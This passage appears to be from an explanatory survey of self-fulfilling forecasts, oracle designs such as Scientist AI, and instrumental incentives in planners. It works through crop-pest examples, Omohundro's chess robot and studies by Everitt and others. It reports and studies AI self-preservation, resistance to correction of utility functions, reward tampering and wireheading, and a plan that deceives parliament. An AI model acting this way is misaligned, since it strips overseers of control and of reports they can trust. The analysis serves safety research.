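Ordinary retraining is enough to bring predictions to a fixed point. Suppose the crop-pest service announces a 0.3 probability of success in many districts each year. About 5% of the programmes succeed, developers retrain the service on the results, and it announces 0.05 from then on. If it had started at 0.6, about 90% would have succeeded and it would have settled at 0.9. Oesterheld and colleagues recommend methods of this kind, which move predictions towards the observed probabilities without rewarding the predictor for changing those probabilities. The predictions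 end up honest, and training doesn't choose between fixed points to reduce error or achieve any other goal. But whether the pest programmes succeed then depends on the starting prediction, which may be an accident of how developers set up the system.

A forecaster can also reach a fixed point without indexical self-knowledge. *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren't Always About Self-Awareness* considers a Predict-O-Matic whose world model contains a machine it doesn't understand, but whose predictions always seem to come true. The Predict-O-Matic may then keep revising its story of the future until the story is consistent with what such a machine would predict. To do this, it must believe that very good predictors exist and update cyclically, but it doesn't have to recognise the machine as itself.

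### Counting, ignoring or removing the effect

Rubi and Johannes mainly consider an oracle trained on historical data, in which none of its predictions affected anything. Such data cannot determine how the oracle will treat its own influence, because several rules would give the same answers in training and different answers only once people start reading the output.

An oracle might be consequence-aware, meaning that it considers the effect of its prediction when choosing what to predict. If it maximises its expected score, it announces 0.05 in the farmers example. It might instead report a probability that is accurate given the report's effect, with no preference between 0.05 and 0.9. Rubi and Johannes think training might favour truthful reporting, because finding the best-scoring report takes an extra calculation that brings no benefit on historical data.

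A consequence-blind oracle ignores any connection between its prediction and the world. It may model the computer it runs on in detail without linking that computer to the prediction it is making. Suppose its world model gives a 50% chance that "the service" will announce at least 0.5. It then predicts success with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.475. The ministry publishes this number, which is below 0.5, so the farmers stay away and the real probability is 0.05.

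A counterfactual oracle predicts what would happen in a world where its output has no influence. In the original proposal, by the AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong, this is a world where nobody reads the prediction until the question has been settled. If enough farmers would join without an announcement to give the programme a 0.3 chance, the oracle would predict 0.3. That is correct for a world where nobody reads the prediction, but the real chance falls to 0.05 once the ministry publishes it. Such an oracle is better suited to questions whose answers don't depend on who reads the prediction, such as how many larvae survive a given dose of pesticide.

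To train a counterfactual oracle, developers would hide a small random share of its predictions until the answers are known, and update the oracle only on those. This training is slow and discards much useful information. Information about a hidden prediction can also leak. If the ministry badly wants an answer, it may reword the question and act on the second reply, so the oracle still influences the result. Rubi and Johannes also imagine two companies whose counterfactual oracles both forecast semiconductor prices. Each oracle assumes that its own forecast is hidden but that people will read the other's, so it predicts how they will react to the other forecast. The pair of forecasts is stable only at a fixed point. Predicting a world in which no oracles can exist would avoid this problem, but nobody knows how to train an oracle to do that, and such a world may be too different from ours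 for the predictions to be useful.

An oracle can also describe an imaginary world while choosing its words for their effect on real readers. Rubi and Johannes therefore think a counterfactual oracle is safer only to the extent that it is blind to the effects of its answers.

### Scientist AI

A more recent proposal, Scientist AI, would let a system forecast the effects of its outputs while removing any reward for causing those effects. It comes from the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, many of them at the research organisation LawZero. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory, much of which consists of requirements that a future system would have to meet.

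Its central component is a Predictor, which takes a statement and some context and returns the probability that the statement is true. The Predictor is trained to match the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from a fixed set of starting beliefs (the prior) and a fixed dataset. Before training, another process labels the data, recording measurements, proofs and the results of computations as facts, and nearly everything else as communication acts, such as "the pesticide dealer said that the spray is harmless". The Predictor then has to estimate whether the spray is harmless, as one possible explanation of what the dealer said. This labelling is meant to stop the Predictor from imitating what people say, including any goals they express.

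An accurate forecaster might still steer events. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives the example of a footballer who forecasts that Brazil will lose the World Cup and then throws the game. The proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training, in which the real-world effects of a system's outputs never influence how it is updated or selected. Developers may not reward the system for what happens after it answers, or compare several trained versions in use and keep the one whose forecasts came true most often. They may add observed effects of its answers to the dataset for a new training run, but only as ordinary evidence about the world.

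Bengio and colleagues also express this rule as a symmetry. Possible futures can be relabelled without changing the past or any prior probability, for example by swapping heads and tails in all future coin tosses. Consequence-invariant training must treat a predictor and its relabelled version alike. In one example, a marker moves one step left or right along a number line, and the announced probability of a step to the right becomes the real probability if it lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Every announcement in that range is a fixed point, so a predictor could steer the marker while still predicting accurately. But a predictor with the symmetry can't push the marker towards +10 from both sides of 0, because any pull towards +10 on one side must be matched by a pull towards −10 on the other. It could still push the marker towards 0, which is its own mirror image. The protection therefore depends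 on which symmetries the world has. Bengio and colleagues leave the exact relation between this formal condition and the plain rule to future work.

The Predictor forecasts the effects of its own output by treating that output as set from outside. In causal model notation, do(announce 0.3) means that somebody sets the announcement to 0.3, regardless of what the Predictor would have announced. A good Predictor would estimate the probability of success as 0.05 given do(announce 0.3) and 0.9 given do(announce 0.9). The training signal pushes both estimates towards the posterior and does not favor either future.

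A separate program, the scaffold, decides what to release. It looks for probabilities that the Predictor would still give if they were announced, which here are 0.05 and 0.9. If there are several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that people can audit, such as picking the one with the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can release a number that comes close to meeting this condition. In the case of the complacent farmers, an announcement just below 0.5 would miss the real probability by about 0.2.

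The scaffold also uses the Predictor as a guardrail. For each answer, it compares the predicted risk of harm if the answer is released with the risk if it is withheld, and withholds the answer if release would increase the risk too much. In an example from LawZero, a user asks whether certain steps would produce a deadly toxin. The Predictor gives a 55% chance that they would and a 30% chance that releasing this answer would cause harm, so the scaffold withholds it.

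### Why training might not produce a dangerous Predictor

Real training only approaches the Bayesian posterior, so it could produce a Predictor whose remaining errors are dangerous. Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event, such as escape from human oversight, and call a Predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount. They group possible Predictors into bands with similar training error. Let R be the largest share of dangerous Predictors in any band before training, and C the largest factor by which training can increase that share within a band. At every step of training, the probability of having a dangerous Predictor is at most C × R. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the bound would be one in a million.

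The proof only has to average over the bands, so the argument depends on R and C being small. Bengio and colleagues expect R to be small because serious harm would take many wrong safety judgements that all support the same plan. They imagine a mental-health chatbot that gradually harms 100 users, with 100 critical turns in each conversation. The guardrail would have to misjudge all 10,000 turns. If the errors were independent and each had a 1% chance, the probability of misjudging every turn would be 10 to the power of −20,000. They expect C to be modest because the training signal contains no information about which Predictors would cause harm.

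The chatbot figure is only an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Many errors may have the same cause. A Predictor that wrongly treats flattery as harmless could misjudge thousands of flattering replies in the same way without any coordination. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem in an appendix. Their estimate of rarity can fail if harmful errors lie in directions that the training loss hardly penalises. They say nobody can compute R or C directly in practice. Researchers could refute a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors with similar training error, but failing to find them would not confirm it.

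The argument also assumes that the prior and the dataset are neutral, meaning that nobody has arranged them to steer events through the posterior. The ideal posterior must be safe behind the guardrail over the whole period of use, because releases that are acceptable individually could add up to something worse. The theorem measures harm by the posterior's own probabilities, so it does not protect against hazards that the data don't reveal. The guarantee covers a single Predictor and excludes deliberate misuse and harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

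Customers could also reintroduce selection for the effects of predictions. Suppose two companies sell equally honest Predictors, but in the farmers example one company's scaffold settles on 0.05 and the other's on 0.9. A ministry that renews its contract with whichever company has the lower squared error will keep the one that predicts failure. The ministry has then selected a system for the effects of its output, even though neither company has broken the rule for training. The companies could prevent this by publicly agreeing on how a scaffold should choose among fixed points, but few ministries would think to ask for such an agreement.

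### The cost in accuracy

One objection to such proposals is that an AI that ignores its own effects will be least accurate when people rely on it most. The farmers example supports this objection for consequence-blind and counterfactual oracles, which announced probabilities of 0.475 and 0.3 when the real probability turned out to be 0.05. The objection is much weaker against Scientist AI, whose Predictor forecasts its own effects as it would any other causal chain.

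The Predictor would still have to rely on general knowledge of how people respond to forecasts, because historical data contain few examples of people reacting to this Predictor. Bengio and colleagues suggest adding small artificial cases of performative prediction to the training data. The do notation also discards the kind of evidence that Meulemans and colleagues' agents draw from their own choices. If a neighbouring ministry puts a similar question to the same Predictor, setting one answer from outside does not change the prediction of the other answer.

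### Searching with an honest Predictor

A more serious objection is that a planner needs more than a Predictor. A programmer could use Scientist AI for planning by making the Predictor the world model of the crop-pest service and scoring each plan by the probability that no pest remains given do(output this plan). The Predictor itself still does not aim at any result, but the search selects outputs for their consequences.

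If the real probability of success is 0.3 + 0.5p, where p is the announced probability, a scaffold that releases only fixed points announces 0.6, and the programme succeeds with probability 0.6. A search that maximises success announces 1, which raises the real probability to 0.8. If queried about that announcement, the Predictor would correctly return 0.8, so the exaggeration comes entirely from the search. A ministry that insists on honest announcements therefore has to accept a lower chance of eradicating the pest.

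A search also makes the Predictor's errors matter more. Among thousands of plans, the one with the highest predicted success is likely to be one the Predictor overrates. The rarity argument is about Predictors whose errors happen to combine harmfully, but a search can find a single error that raises a plan's predicted success, wherever that error occurs. The guardrail might catch the resulting plan, but the search could also find plans whose harm the guardrail underestimates. Bengio and colleagues say their guarantees cover only the Predictor, and they leave the safety of agents built on it to later work. They also say that defining harm well enough to withstand such optimisation would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

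An honest Predictor would still be useful inside such a planner. The goal would be in code that people can read and change, and they could query the Predictor about a plan's side effects without creating an incentive for it to hide them. But an honest Predictor wouldn't remove the worry Tallinn raised in 2011, that anyone can connect a simple program that acts on the predictions. If the programmer's score is the probability that no pest remains, the search will credit a plan with every effect that raises that probability, including effects on the farmers who read the plan and on the planner's later runs.

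## When does a plan search favour keeping the planner running?

The crop-pest service scores a plan by the probability that no pest remains, so its search will favour keeping the planner in use only if a later run would raise that probability and the plan can affect whether that run happens. Researchers look for such links by drawing causal influence diagrams of the decision problem, in which arrows run from causes to effects. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for the quantity to maximise, and circles for everything else. A dotted arrow into a square shows information the decision can depend on.

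### Following the arrows

In a diagram of the service, the square is the plan it prints and the diamond is the absence of the pest at the end of the third year. One chain of arrows runs from the plan to the planner's availability a year later, then to the revised plan, then to the pest. Another arrow runs from the plan to the pesticide dealers' profits, which have no outgoing arrows. The weather has an arrow to the pest but none from the plan.

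Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) proved in *Agent Incentives* that, in such diagrams with a single decision, an agent can have an instrumental incentive to control something only if a path of arrows leads from the decision, through that thing, to the score. The dealers' profits are not on such a path because they don't affect the pest. The weather isn't either, because no plan can change it, although the service would get better results if one could. The planner's availability is on such a path.

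Passing the diagram test shows only that an incentive is possible, because an arrow means that one thing may affect another, and the effect may be zero. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) therefore uses diagrams to rule out instrumental goals but not to establish that one exists. A diagram also can't show which of two incentives is stronger.

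The way designers score the system often determines whether there is a path. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) compares several designs for question-answering systems. In ordinary supervised learning, the system learns to match correct answers that were produced independently of its own, so no path leads from its answer through the world to its score. A path appears if the system's predictions are performative. A counterfactual oracle removes that path because nobody reads the answers that count towards its score. The crop-pest service has a path because the ministry wants it to score plans by their real results.

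For a plan search, the path also has to be in the planner's own world model. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, discuss a man who sets out to kill his uncle and, on the way, accidentally runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He didn't intend to kill his uncle that way, because he didn't know the pedestrian was his uncle. Similarly, if the service's world model leaves out the service's own availability, the search can't favour a plan for protecting that availability, even if the ministry is about to cancel the contract.

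### Three plans for the pest

Suppose the search has found three plans. Plan A is a fixed three-year schedule that succeeds with probability 0.70. Plan B consults the planner again after a year. It succeeds with probability 0.80 if the planner is available then and 0.62 if it isn't, because the schedule for the later years depends on the planner's advice. Because of the row over costs, the probability that the planner will be available is only 0.6. Plan B therefore scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.62 = 0.728, which is higher than Plan A's 0.70.

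Plan C is Plan B with a contract paid in advance and a backup generator for the data centre. These raise the chance that the planner is available to 0.95, but they take money from pest control, which lowers the probability of success by 0.01. Plan C scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.62 − 0.01 = 0.781, and the search picks it.

Plan C beats Plan B by 0.053. Being without the planner costs 0.80 − 0.62 = 0.18, and the protective steps make this 0.35 less likely. They are therefore worth 0.35 × 0.18 = 0.063, against a cost of 0.01. In general, a search prefers a plan with protection to the same plan without it when

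(gain in availability) × (loss if the planner is absent) > cost of protection.

This rule doesn't compare Plan C with plans that never consult the planner again. Suppose the chance of availability without protection were 0.4 and protection subtracted 0.095 from a plan's value. The increased chance of availability would add 0.55 × 0.18 = 0.099, so Plan C would still beat Plan B, by 0.696 to 0.692. But the search would choose Plan A, which scores 0.70 without running the planner again.

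Ward and colleagues test whether an agent brings something about in order to achieve its goal by checking whether it would still have reason to act if the same result were guaranteed under another action. Their example is a coffee-fetching robot that buys beans, operates the espresso machine and resists anyone who tries to switch it off before it has finished. It would skip any of these steps whose result was guaranteed anyway. If the ministry guaranteed an availability of 0.95 under every plan, Plan B would score 0.791 and the search would drop the generator and the early payment. The search therefore has an instrumental incentive to keep the planner running, whether or not that counts as the planner's own preference.

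The rule also treats all means of protection alike, apart from their cost. Suppose another plan has the ministry's staff hide the cost overrun from parliament until the second run is over. If this raised availability to 0.98 and cost nothing, the plan would score 0.7964 and beat Plan C, because the score includes no penalty for deception. People would still have to read the plan and agree to carry it out, a safeguard that a robot acting on its own plans would lack.

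### Substitutes and replacements

Suppose that a rival service could do the second run if the planner were absent, and that the result would then be 0.79 instead of 0.62. Plan B scores 0.6 × 0.80 + 0.4 × 0.79 = 0.796, and Plan C scores 0.95 × 0.80 + 0.05 × 0.79 − 0.01 = 0.7895. The loss from the planner's absence is now only 0.01, so the same gain in availability adds just 0.0035 to the score. That is less than the 0.01 deducted for protection, so the search drops the protection. It would do the same for any substitute result above about 0.771.

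The planner's availability still has some value here, since the second run would go slightly better with the planner than with its rival, but not enough to justify what it would take to preserve it. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow draws the same distinction between what is useful to have and what is worth pursuing. Being a billionaire might help him pursue his ends, but he is not at all likely to try to become one, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take to get it. Whether something is worth pursuing depends on how useful it would be, what must be given up to get it, the chance of failure and the alternatives.

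A search can even favour removing its planner. Suppose the ministry could replace the service with a newer one at the same cost of 0.01 and with the same availability of 0.95, and that a second run on the newer service would succeed with probability 0.85. If the new service turned out to be absent, the result would still be 0.62. This plan scores 0.95 × 0.85 + 0.05 × 0.62 − 0.01 = 0.8285, which beats Plan C. The search recommends the replacement for the same reason that it recommended the generator. (An "ignorant" agent, which plans as if its present policy will make all later choices, would miss this advantage.)

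In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) describes a theorem by Elliott Thornley with the same symmetry. The agent can prevent someone from pressing its shutdown button, leave the button alone, or try to press it. Under six assumptions, the agent reliably prevents the press if it prefers what it expects to happen without one, and reliably tries to press the button if it prefers what it expects to happen after a shutdown. One of the assumptions is that the agent cares about the results of interfering with the button but not about the interference itself. A planner that has to use resources to protect itself can prefer to stay in use and still leave the button alone.

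### Four conditions

These cases show what has to be true before protecting the planner can raise a plan's score.

- Later runs must matter to the outcome. If the survey after a year never changed the plan, the result would be the same with or without the planner.
- Plans must be able to affect whether later runs happen. If a law guaranteed the contract and the power supply, no plan could raise availability any further.
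- The time horizon must reach the later runs. If the ministry wanted the pest gone within eleven months, a run in month twelve would come too late to count.
- There must be no equal substitute for the planner.

If any of these four conditions fails completely, one factor in the multiplication is zero, so protecting the planner has no expected benefit and isn't worth even a little effort. Protection can still require too much of a sacrifice when all four hold.

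The third condition limits the incentive to keep the planner running, but doesn't always limit how long it runs. The crop-pest score ignores everything after the third year, so keeping the service in use beyond that doesn't improve a plan's score. But if a ten-year contract were cheaper than a three-year one, the search would recommend the ten-year contract, and the service would stay in use long after the period the score covers.

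Designers can also remove the second condition deliberately. Everitt, Carey and colleagues discuss a system that recommends posts and could get more clicks by changing its users' opinions. They suggest rewarding it for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original preferences, so that changing opinions no longer helps. The ministry could similarly score every plan as if availability were always 0.6. Plan B's score would stay at 0.728 and Plan C's would fall to 0.718, so the search would pick Plan B. This would lower the real probability of success by 0.053, but no plan would score higher for protecting the planner.

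### Omohundro's chess robot

The best-known general argument that AI systems will protect themselves comes from Steve Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2007). He uses "drives" to mean tendencies that will be present in sufficiently advanced systems unless something explicitly counteracts them. In a 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he defined an intelligent system as one that takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal, whatever that is. A chess-playing robot can't play chess once somebody turns it off, so any action that lets this happen has very low value by the robot's own standard, and the robot will try to prevent being turned off.

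*Rational agents have universal drives* (2013) adds that if the robot expects a roboticist to keep trying to unplug it, it has an incentive to stop the roboticist permanently. The robot's utility function rewards winning as many games as possible and doesn't penalise murder.

The chess robot meets all four conditions, mostly because of how Omohundro words its goal. The goal concerns the robot's own wins, so no other player can substitute for it. The goal has no end date, so the robot always misses some games if it is turned off. The robot can also act directly on the people around it. Small changes to the goal weaken the argument considerably. A robot that only has to win one game by noon has no reason to protect itself after noon. If the goal were that somebody should play good chess, the robot might do best by giving its place to a stronger program.

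Omohundro's shorter version, *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016), makes one of the conditions explicit. A system whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on if "being turned off means that you play no chess". He adds that the same logic applies to almost any simple goal, apart from "perverse" ones such as the goal of turning oneself off. But winning one game by noon is a simple goal that isn't perverse, and it gives the system no reason to stay on after noon. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, state the argument more carefully. A system built to maximise the number of paperclips has an incentive to preserve itself if it predicts that the universe would contain fewer paperclips without it. That prediction takes into account anything else that might make paperclips in its place.

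Omohundro accepts that losing one copy of a planner matters less when many are running, but he expects each copy to protect itself anyway, because it will be more certain of its own commitment to its goals than of anyone else's. In the crop-pest example, suppose a copy of the service is ready to do the second run, but with probability d its goals have changed and its advice is useless, which makes the result 0.62. The planner's absence then lowers the result by 0.18 × d on average, and protecting the planner gains 0.063 × d. That gain exceeds the 0.01 lost by protecting it only if d is above about 16%. That much doubt seems excessive for an exact copy under the same management, though it may be reasonable for a rival's system.

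LessWrong Wiki's *Basic AI drives* gives a better reason to think that substitutes will be scarce, which is that a sufficiently advanced AI will probably be the best entity to achieve its own goals. This is plausible for a system far ahead of all others, but less so for a commercial planner whose maker expects to release a better version within a year.

### How many goals meet the conditions?

A chess example isn't enough to support Omohundro's claim about almost any goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares provide some support for the related claim that agents will gather resources. Their model universe has several regions, and the agent cares about the final state of only some of them. They prove that gathering resources in a region the agent doesn't care about never lowers its score, provided it uses only unallocated resources and gets them all back. Since resources only add to what the agent can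 do, it has no reason to hold back unless it cares about that region. This is like setting the cost of protection to zero in the crop-pest rule, which makes any improvement in availability worthwhile if the planner's absence would do any harm. The theorem doesn't directly cover self-preservation, because the model keeps the agent separate from the regions it acts on.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) discusses a result about shutdown by Turner and colleagues. In many models of decision making, a shut-down agent stays in one state for ever, while an agent that keeps running can still reach many others. If the running agent could end up in any of three other permanent states, and its reward is equally likely to be highest in any of the four, shutdown is the best choice only one time in four.

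This result is about agents that maximise their average reward over an unlimited future. Turner and colleagues conjecture that something similar holds for agents that discount the future only slightly, multiplying the reward by a number γ close to 1 for each step they look ahead. A reward ten steps away keeps about 90% of its weight if γ is 0.99, but only 35% if γ is 0.9.

Counting shutdown as a single state also ignores what happens in the world afterwards. The pest may or may not survive after somebody switches the planner off. If the planner's score depends on the pest, shutdown leads to many different outcomes, some of which score very highly.

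Gallow's analysis allows for this, because he defines an agent's desires over complete ways the world could be. He imagines a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires and asks which actions those desires would make rational. He finds that we should not give better than even odds that the agent will choose what promotes its own survival. He does find some biases, including one towards preserving its present desires and another towards choices that leave it more choices later. The second may sometimes favour survival, but Gallow stresses that it is not the same as a bias towards survival. He also gives the example of an agent whose only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible. Gathering resources or improving itself would only delay the milk.

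Thorstad raises a different difficulty. An agent may have several goals, and self-preservation may help with one and conflict with another, so we can't predict what the agent will do without knowing how much weight each goal has. For example, suppose the crop-pest score also included a penalty for plans that tie the ministry to a supplier. A penalty above 0.053 on Plan C would make the search choose Plan B.

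We can't learn much about the crop-pest service from random desires, because its designers chose the score and can read it. They can estimate how much a second run would add and whether protecting the planner would raise the score. Open-ended goals, such as running a company or keeping a power grid working, have long horizons, and later decisions nearly always matter. Omohundro's argument is much stronger for these goals, as long as no equally good system could take over.

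### Keeping planners with the same goal

*P₂B* (short for "Plan to P₂B Better"), a blog post on why planning is powerful, gives a more general account that also covers substitutes and replacements. On this account, nearly every goal gives a planner reason to bring about more or better planning towards that goal. Self-preservation, which reuses an existing planner, is one way to keep planners with the goal in existence. Other ways are building successors and persuading other people to adopt the goal.

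The post describes instrumental goals as ways of "passing the buck". If a planner can't reach its goal by any obvious action, it can do something useful now and leave the rest to another planner, typically its own later self. For example, a person walking through a building looks up from a phone, and a moment later knows where the door handle is and can plan how to reach it. Plan B does the same over a year, by leaving the later decisions to the second run.

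P₂B explains the replacement case better than a drive for self-preservation does. The newer service is a better planner working on the same problem, so the older one has reason to let it take over. Planning towards the goal also continues without the original planner in the substitute case.

But P₂B still depends on the other conditions. In reply to a comment, a co-author suggests that the best way to achieve almost any goal is to focus mostly on better planning and only occasionally on the goal itself. That would be bad advice for the ministry. Even if the planner were certain to be available at no cost, a second run would raise the probability of success only from Plan A's 0.70 to 0.80. If a better fixed schedule reached 0.80 by itself, further planning would add nothing. The post also says that a planner should act directly whenever an obvious action leads towards the goal, which fits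 the example better.

A commenter objects that an agent could have a table listing the best action in every situation. Such an agent could not improve its planning, yet it would still tend to stay alive, because somebody has to carry out the actions in the table. One possible reply is that following the table counts as planning, since the post's definition of a planner includes anything that behaves like one. But by the post's own account, defining planners this broadly makes its main claim close to true by definition.

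The phrase "planners with your goal" is also too narrow for the crop-pest service. Suppose the newer service were built to maximise customer satisfaction, but its plans still eradicated the pest with probability 0.85. The search would still recommend it over the original, because the score depends on what happens to the pest, not on the next planner's goal. A shared goal matters more when a planner has to hand over decisions that nobody can foresee, because there may be no track record and the next planner's goal may be the best available evidence of what it will do.

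## Does knowing about its later runs make a planner protect them?

A planner can correctly predict that its next run is at risk and still ignore that prediction when it ranks plans. Plan C, with its early payment and backup generator, beat Plan B because the score used the predicted chance that the planner would be available for the second run. If the score instead assumes the planner will be available, Plan B scores 0.80 and Plan C scores 0.79. The search then picks Plan B, even though the world model would still predict only a 0.6 chance of a second run.

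Whether a planner protects its later runs depends on what its model contains and how it calculates the value of a plan. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) compares three ways of calculating this value for agents that can change themselves.

### Agents that choose their successors

In the usual model, an agent's actions affect only the environment. Everitt and colleagues split each action into two parts. One part acts on the world, like a move in chess, and the other names the policy that will choose the next action. An agent that names its current policy stays as it is. In a second version, the agent names its next utility function, which gives every history a number between 0 and 1, and its later self tries to maximise that function.

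The model covers deliberate reprogramming and also accidents, such as a Mars rover running into a rock and damaging its computer. Ordinary learning doesn't count as self-modification, because a learning agent still follows a single rule for turning its whole history into actions. Agents in the model can make almost any change to themselves at any time, which is more than real agents can do. The model also assumes "modification independence", which means that self-modification affects the agent's observations and utility only through the actions that follow.

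All three calculations sum expected future utility, discounted by γ for each step. They differ in the utility function used to evaluate the future and the policy assumed for later actions. Here h′ is the history after the next action and observation, π is the policy under evaluation, and uₜ is the present utility function. V(h′, π) is the discounted value of everything after h′ if the actions follow π, and E is the expected value.

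| Agent | Value of an action | Who judges the future | Who chooses later actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | E[uₜ₊₁(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | The utility function in force at each later step | The present policy |
| Ignorant | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, π)] | The present utility function | The present policy |
| Realistic | E[uₜ(h′) + γV(h′, πₜ₊₁)] | The present utility function | The policy that the action installs |

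### The chess player with a bug in its interface

Suppose an AI plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives rewards for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets the AI replace its utility function with one that always returns 1 by typing a command instead of a move.

A hedonistic agent types the command because the new function assigns every future step a value of 1. The total is then 1 + γ + γ² + …, or 1/(1 − γ), the most any agent can get. If γ is 0.9, that comes to 10, whereas an agent that played on and averaged 0.5 per step would get 5. Everitt and colleagues prove that a policy that always makes this change has the highest possible hedonistic value, whatever else it does in the world.

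The agent then has no reason to play good chess. Everitt and colleagues warn that it might care only about surviving to enjoy its new rewards, or might not care whether anyone shuts it down. The theorem doesn't settle which. A function that returns 1 for every history also returns 1 for histories in which somebody unplugs the computer, so the agent gains nothing by surviving unless utility stops at shutdown. It has a clearer reason to stop anyone from restoring the original function, which would usually return less than 1.

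The command makes no difference to an ignorant agent, because the agent assumes its present policy will keep choosing the moves whatever the command does to it. By the second theorem, two policies that don't react to earlier modifications have the same ignorant value if they act identically in the world and differ only in how they modify the agent. Whether the agent types the command therefore depends on how it breaks ties. It is merely indifferent to damage here because, in the model, it can combine any modification with any action in the world. When a useful action also causes damage, as with the rover and the rock, an ignorant agent will take that action for its benefits.

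A realistic agent doesn't type the command. It predicts that a later self that assigned maximum utility to every position would lose more chess games, which is a worse outcome by its present utility function. According to the third theorem, if an agent's first policy is optimal by the realistic calculation, every policy it later adopts will choose actions that are just as good by the original utility function. The agent gives every observation a positive probability, so installing a policy that would do worse after even one observation has a lower expected value than making the same move and keeping the current policy. An optimal agent therefore wouldn't install the worse policy, and the same reasoning applies at each later step.

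*Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) had already shown that, under some usual assumptions, such agents will not choose to modify their utility functions. The proof assumes that an agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. Everitt and colleagues point out that, under this assumption, the result holds even for ignorant agents. Their own theorem covers realistic agents regardless of how they break ties.

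The theorem still allows harmless changes, such as rewriting the code to run faster. It also doesn't rule out the agent changing the chessboard program to report wins that never happened, because the theorem covers only the utility function, not the information that goes into it. And it assumes that the agent knows which of its actions will modify it, which a real agent would have to learn, perhaps by damaging itself.

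The realistic agent is also hard to correct. If its designers chose the wrong utility function, it will resist their attempts to change it. If they wanted its goal to develop as it learned more about what people want, it has reason to turn itself into an agent that no longer learns. Trying random actions usually lowers expected utility, so a realistic agent may remove any feature that makes it try them.

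### Knowing about a change without counting it

Dualistic agents are typically ignorant, because nothing in their models can change them. But Everitt and colleagues remark that an agent whose world model includes self-modification could still optimise the ignorant value function. "Ignorant" therefore describes how an agent calculates value, and an ignorant agent may know a great deal about itself.

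For example, suppose the ministry plans to change the crop-pest service's score before the second run, from the probability that no pest remains to the farmers' average income. The world model predicts that the second run would then choose cheaper measures, and that Plan B would eradicate the pest with probability 0.68 instead of 0.80. A contract clause could forbid the change, but including it would reduce the 0.80 to 0.79. If the second run is certain to happen, a realistic planner compares 0.68 without the clause to 0.79 with it, and includes the clause. An ignorant planner compares 0.80 to 0.79 and leaves it out. Both planners have the same world model, and the ignorant planner could even print the 0.68 next to its recommendation.

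The ignorant calculation is badly wrong when a plan damages the planner. Suppose flooding the low-lying fields would add 0.03 to Plan B's probability of success, with or without a second run, but would also put the data centre out of action. Without the second run, Plan B succeeds with probability 0.62, so with flooding its true probability of success is 0.65. The ignorant planner scores the flooding plan at 0.83 and recommends it over Plan B. Plan A, the fixed schedule that never consults the planner again, would do better than the flooding plan, with a 0.70 probability of success.

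The ministry could catch this mistake by asking the world model what would really happen if it carried out the winning plan. But if it asked this about every plan and used the answers to choose among them, it would be making the realistic calculation. It would then reject the flood, and also choose the generator and the clause.

### Rocks and diamonds

In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues compare realistic and ignorant planning in a small grid world. The agent pushes rocks and diamonds, and its reward at each step depends on how many of each are in a goal area. Each kind of object has a setting, +1 or −1, that determines whether it adds to the reward or subtracts from it. The designers want diamonds, but at first the settings reward rocks instead. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects both settings. Two other squares let the agent flip the settings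 itself.

An ordinary reinforcement learning agent, which maximises whatever reward it receives, sets the rewards for rocks and diamonds to +1 and collects both. Designers can prevent this by having the agent judge all simulated futures by its present reward function. Everitt and colleagues trace this solution to Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent then gains nothing from changing the settings to get easier rewards, but its behaviour can become inconsistent over time. It might push rocks into the goal area for a while and then, after a correction, push them out again to make room for diamonds.

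A realistic agent, which the paper calls "TI-considering" (TI for time inconsistency), predicts that its later self would stop gathering rocks after a correction, so it walks around the user, leaves the settings alone and gathers rocks. A "TI-ignoring" agent plans like the ignorant agent, as if its present reward function will guide all its later actions. It has no reason to avoid the user, so it receives the correction and gathers diamonds. It also has no reason to look for the user, so in a different layout it might have gathered rocks.

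These results assume that the reward function is private, meaning that changing it has no direct effect on the world. This assumption can fail if others can read the function, because an agent might then change its reward function to convince them that it will cooperate. The crop-pest service's score would not be private if the ministry published it and farmers reacted. The results also assume that the reward depends only on the state of the world, such as the number of diamonds in the goal area, and not on what the reward function later becomes. Under these two assumptions, a TI-ignoring agent has no instrumental incentive to influence its reward function.

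The analysis of a TI-considering agent needs a third assumption, that the reward function contains no information about how the world works. Otherwise the agent might change the function to learn something from the user's reaction. If all three assumptions hold, the agent's only possible incentive is to keep the reward function as it is. Which kind of agent is better depends on whether the designers worry more about accidental changes to the reward function or about being unable to change it themselves.

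An agent can also plan for corrections without resisting them. It might treat the user's actions as evidence about the intended reward function and try to maximise that function from the start. In the grid world, such an agent goes to the user as soon as it can, if it trusts the correction. However, an agent that values information might seek it in undesirable ways, such as forcefully interrogating the user. It may also ignore a genuine correction that it wrongly judges to be uninformative. Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent TI-ignoring about changes to the learning process, so that it has no incentive to stop the user from replacing a process that causes trouble.

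### Learning from interruptions

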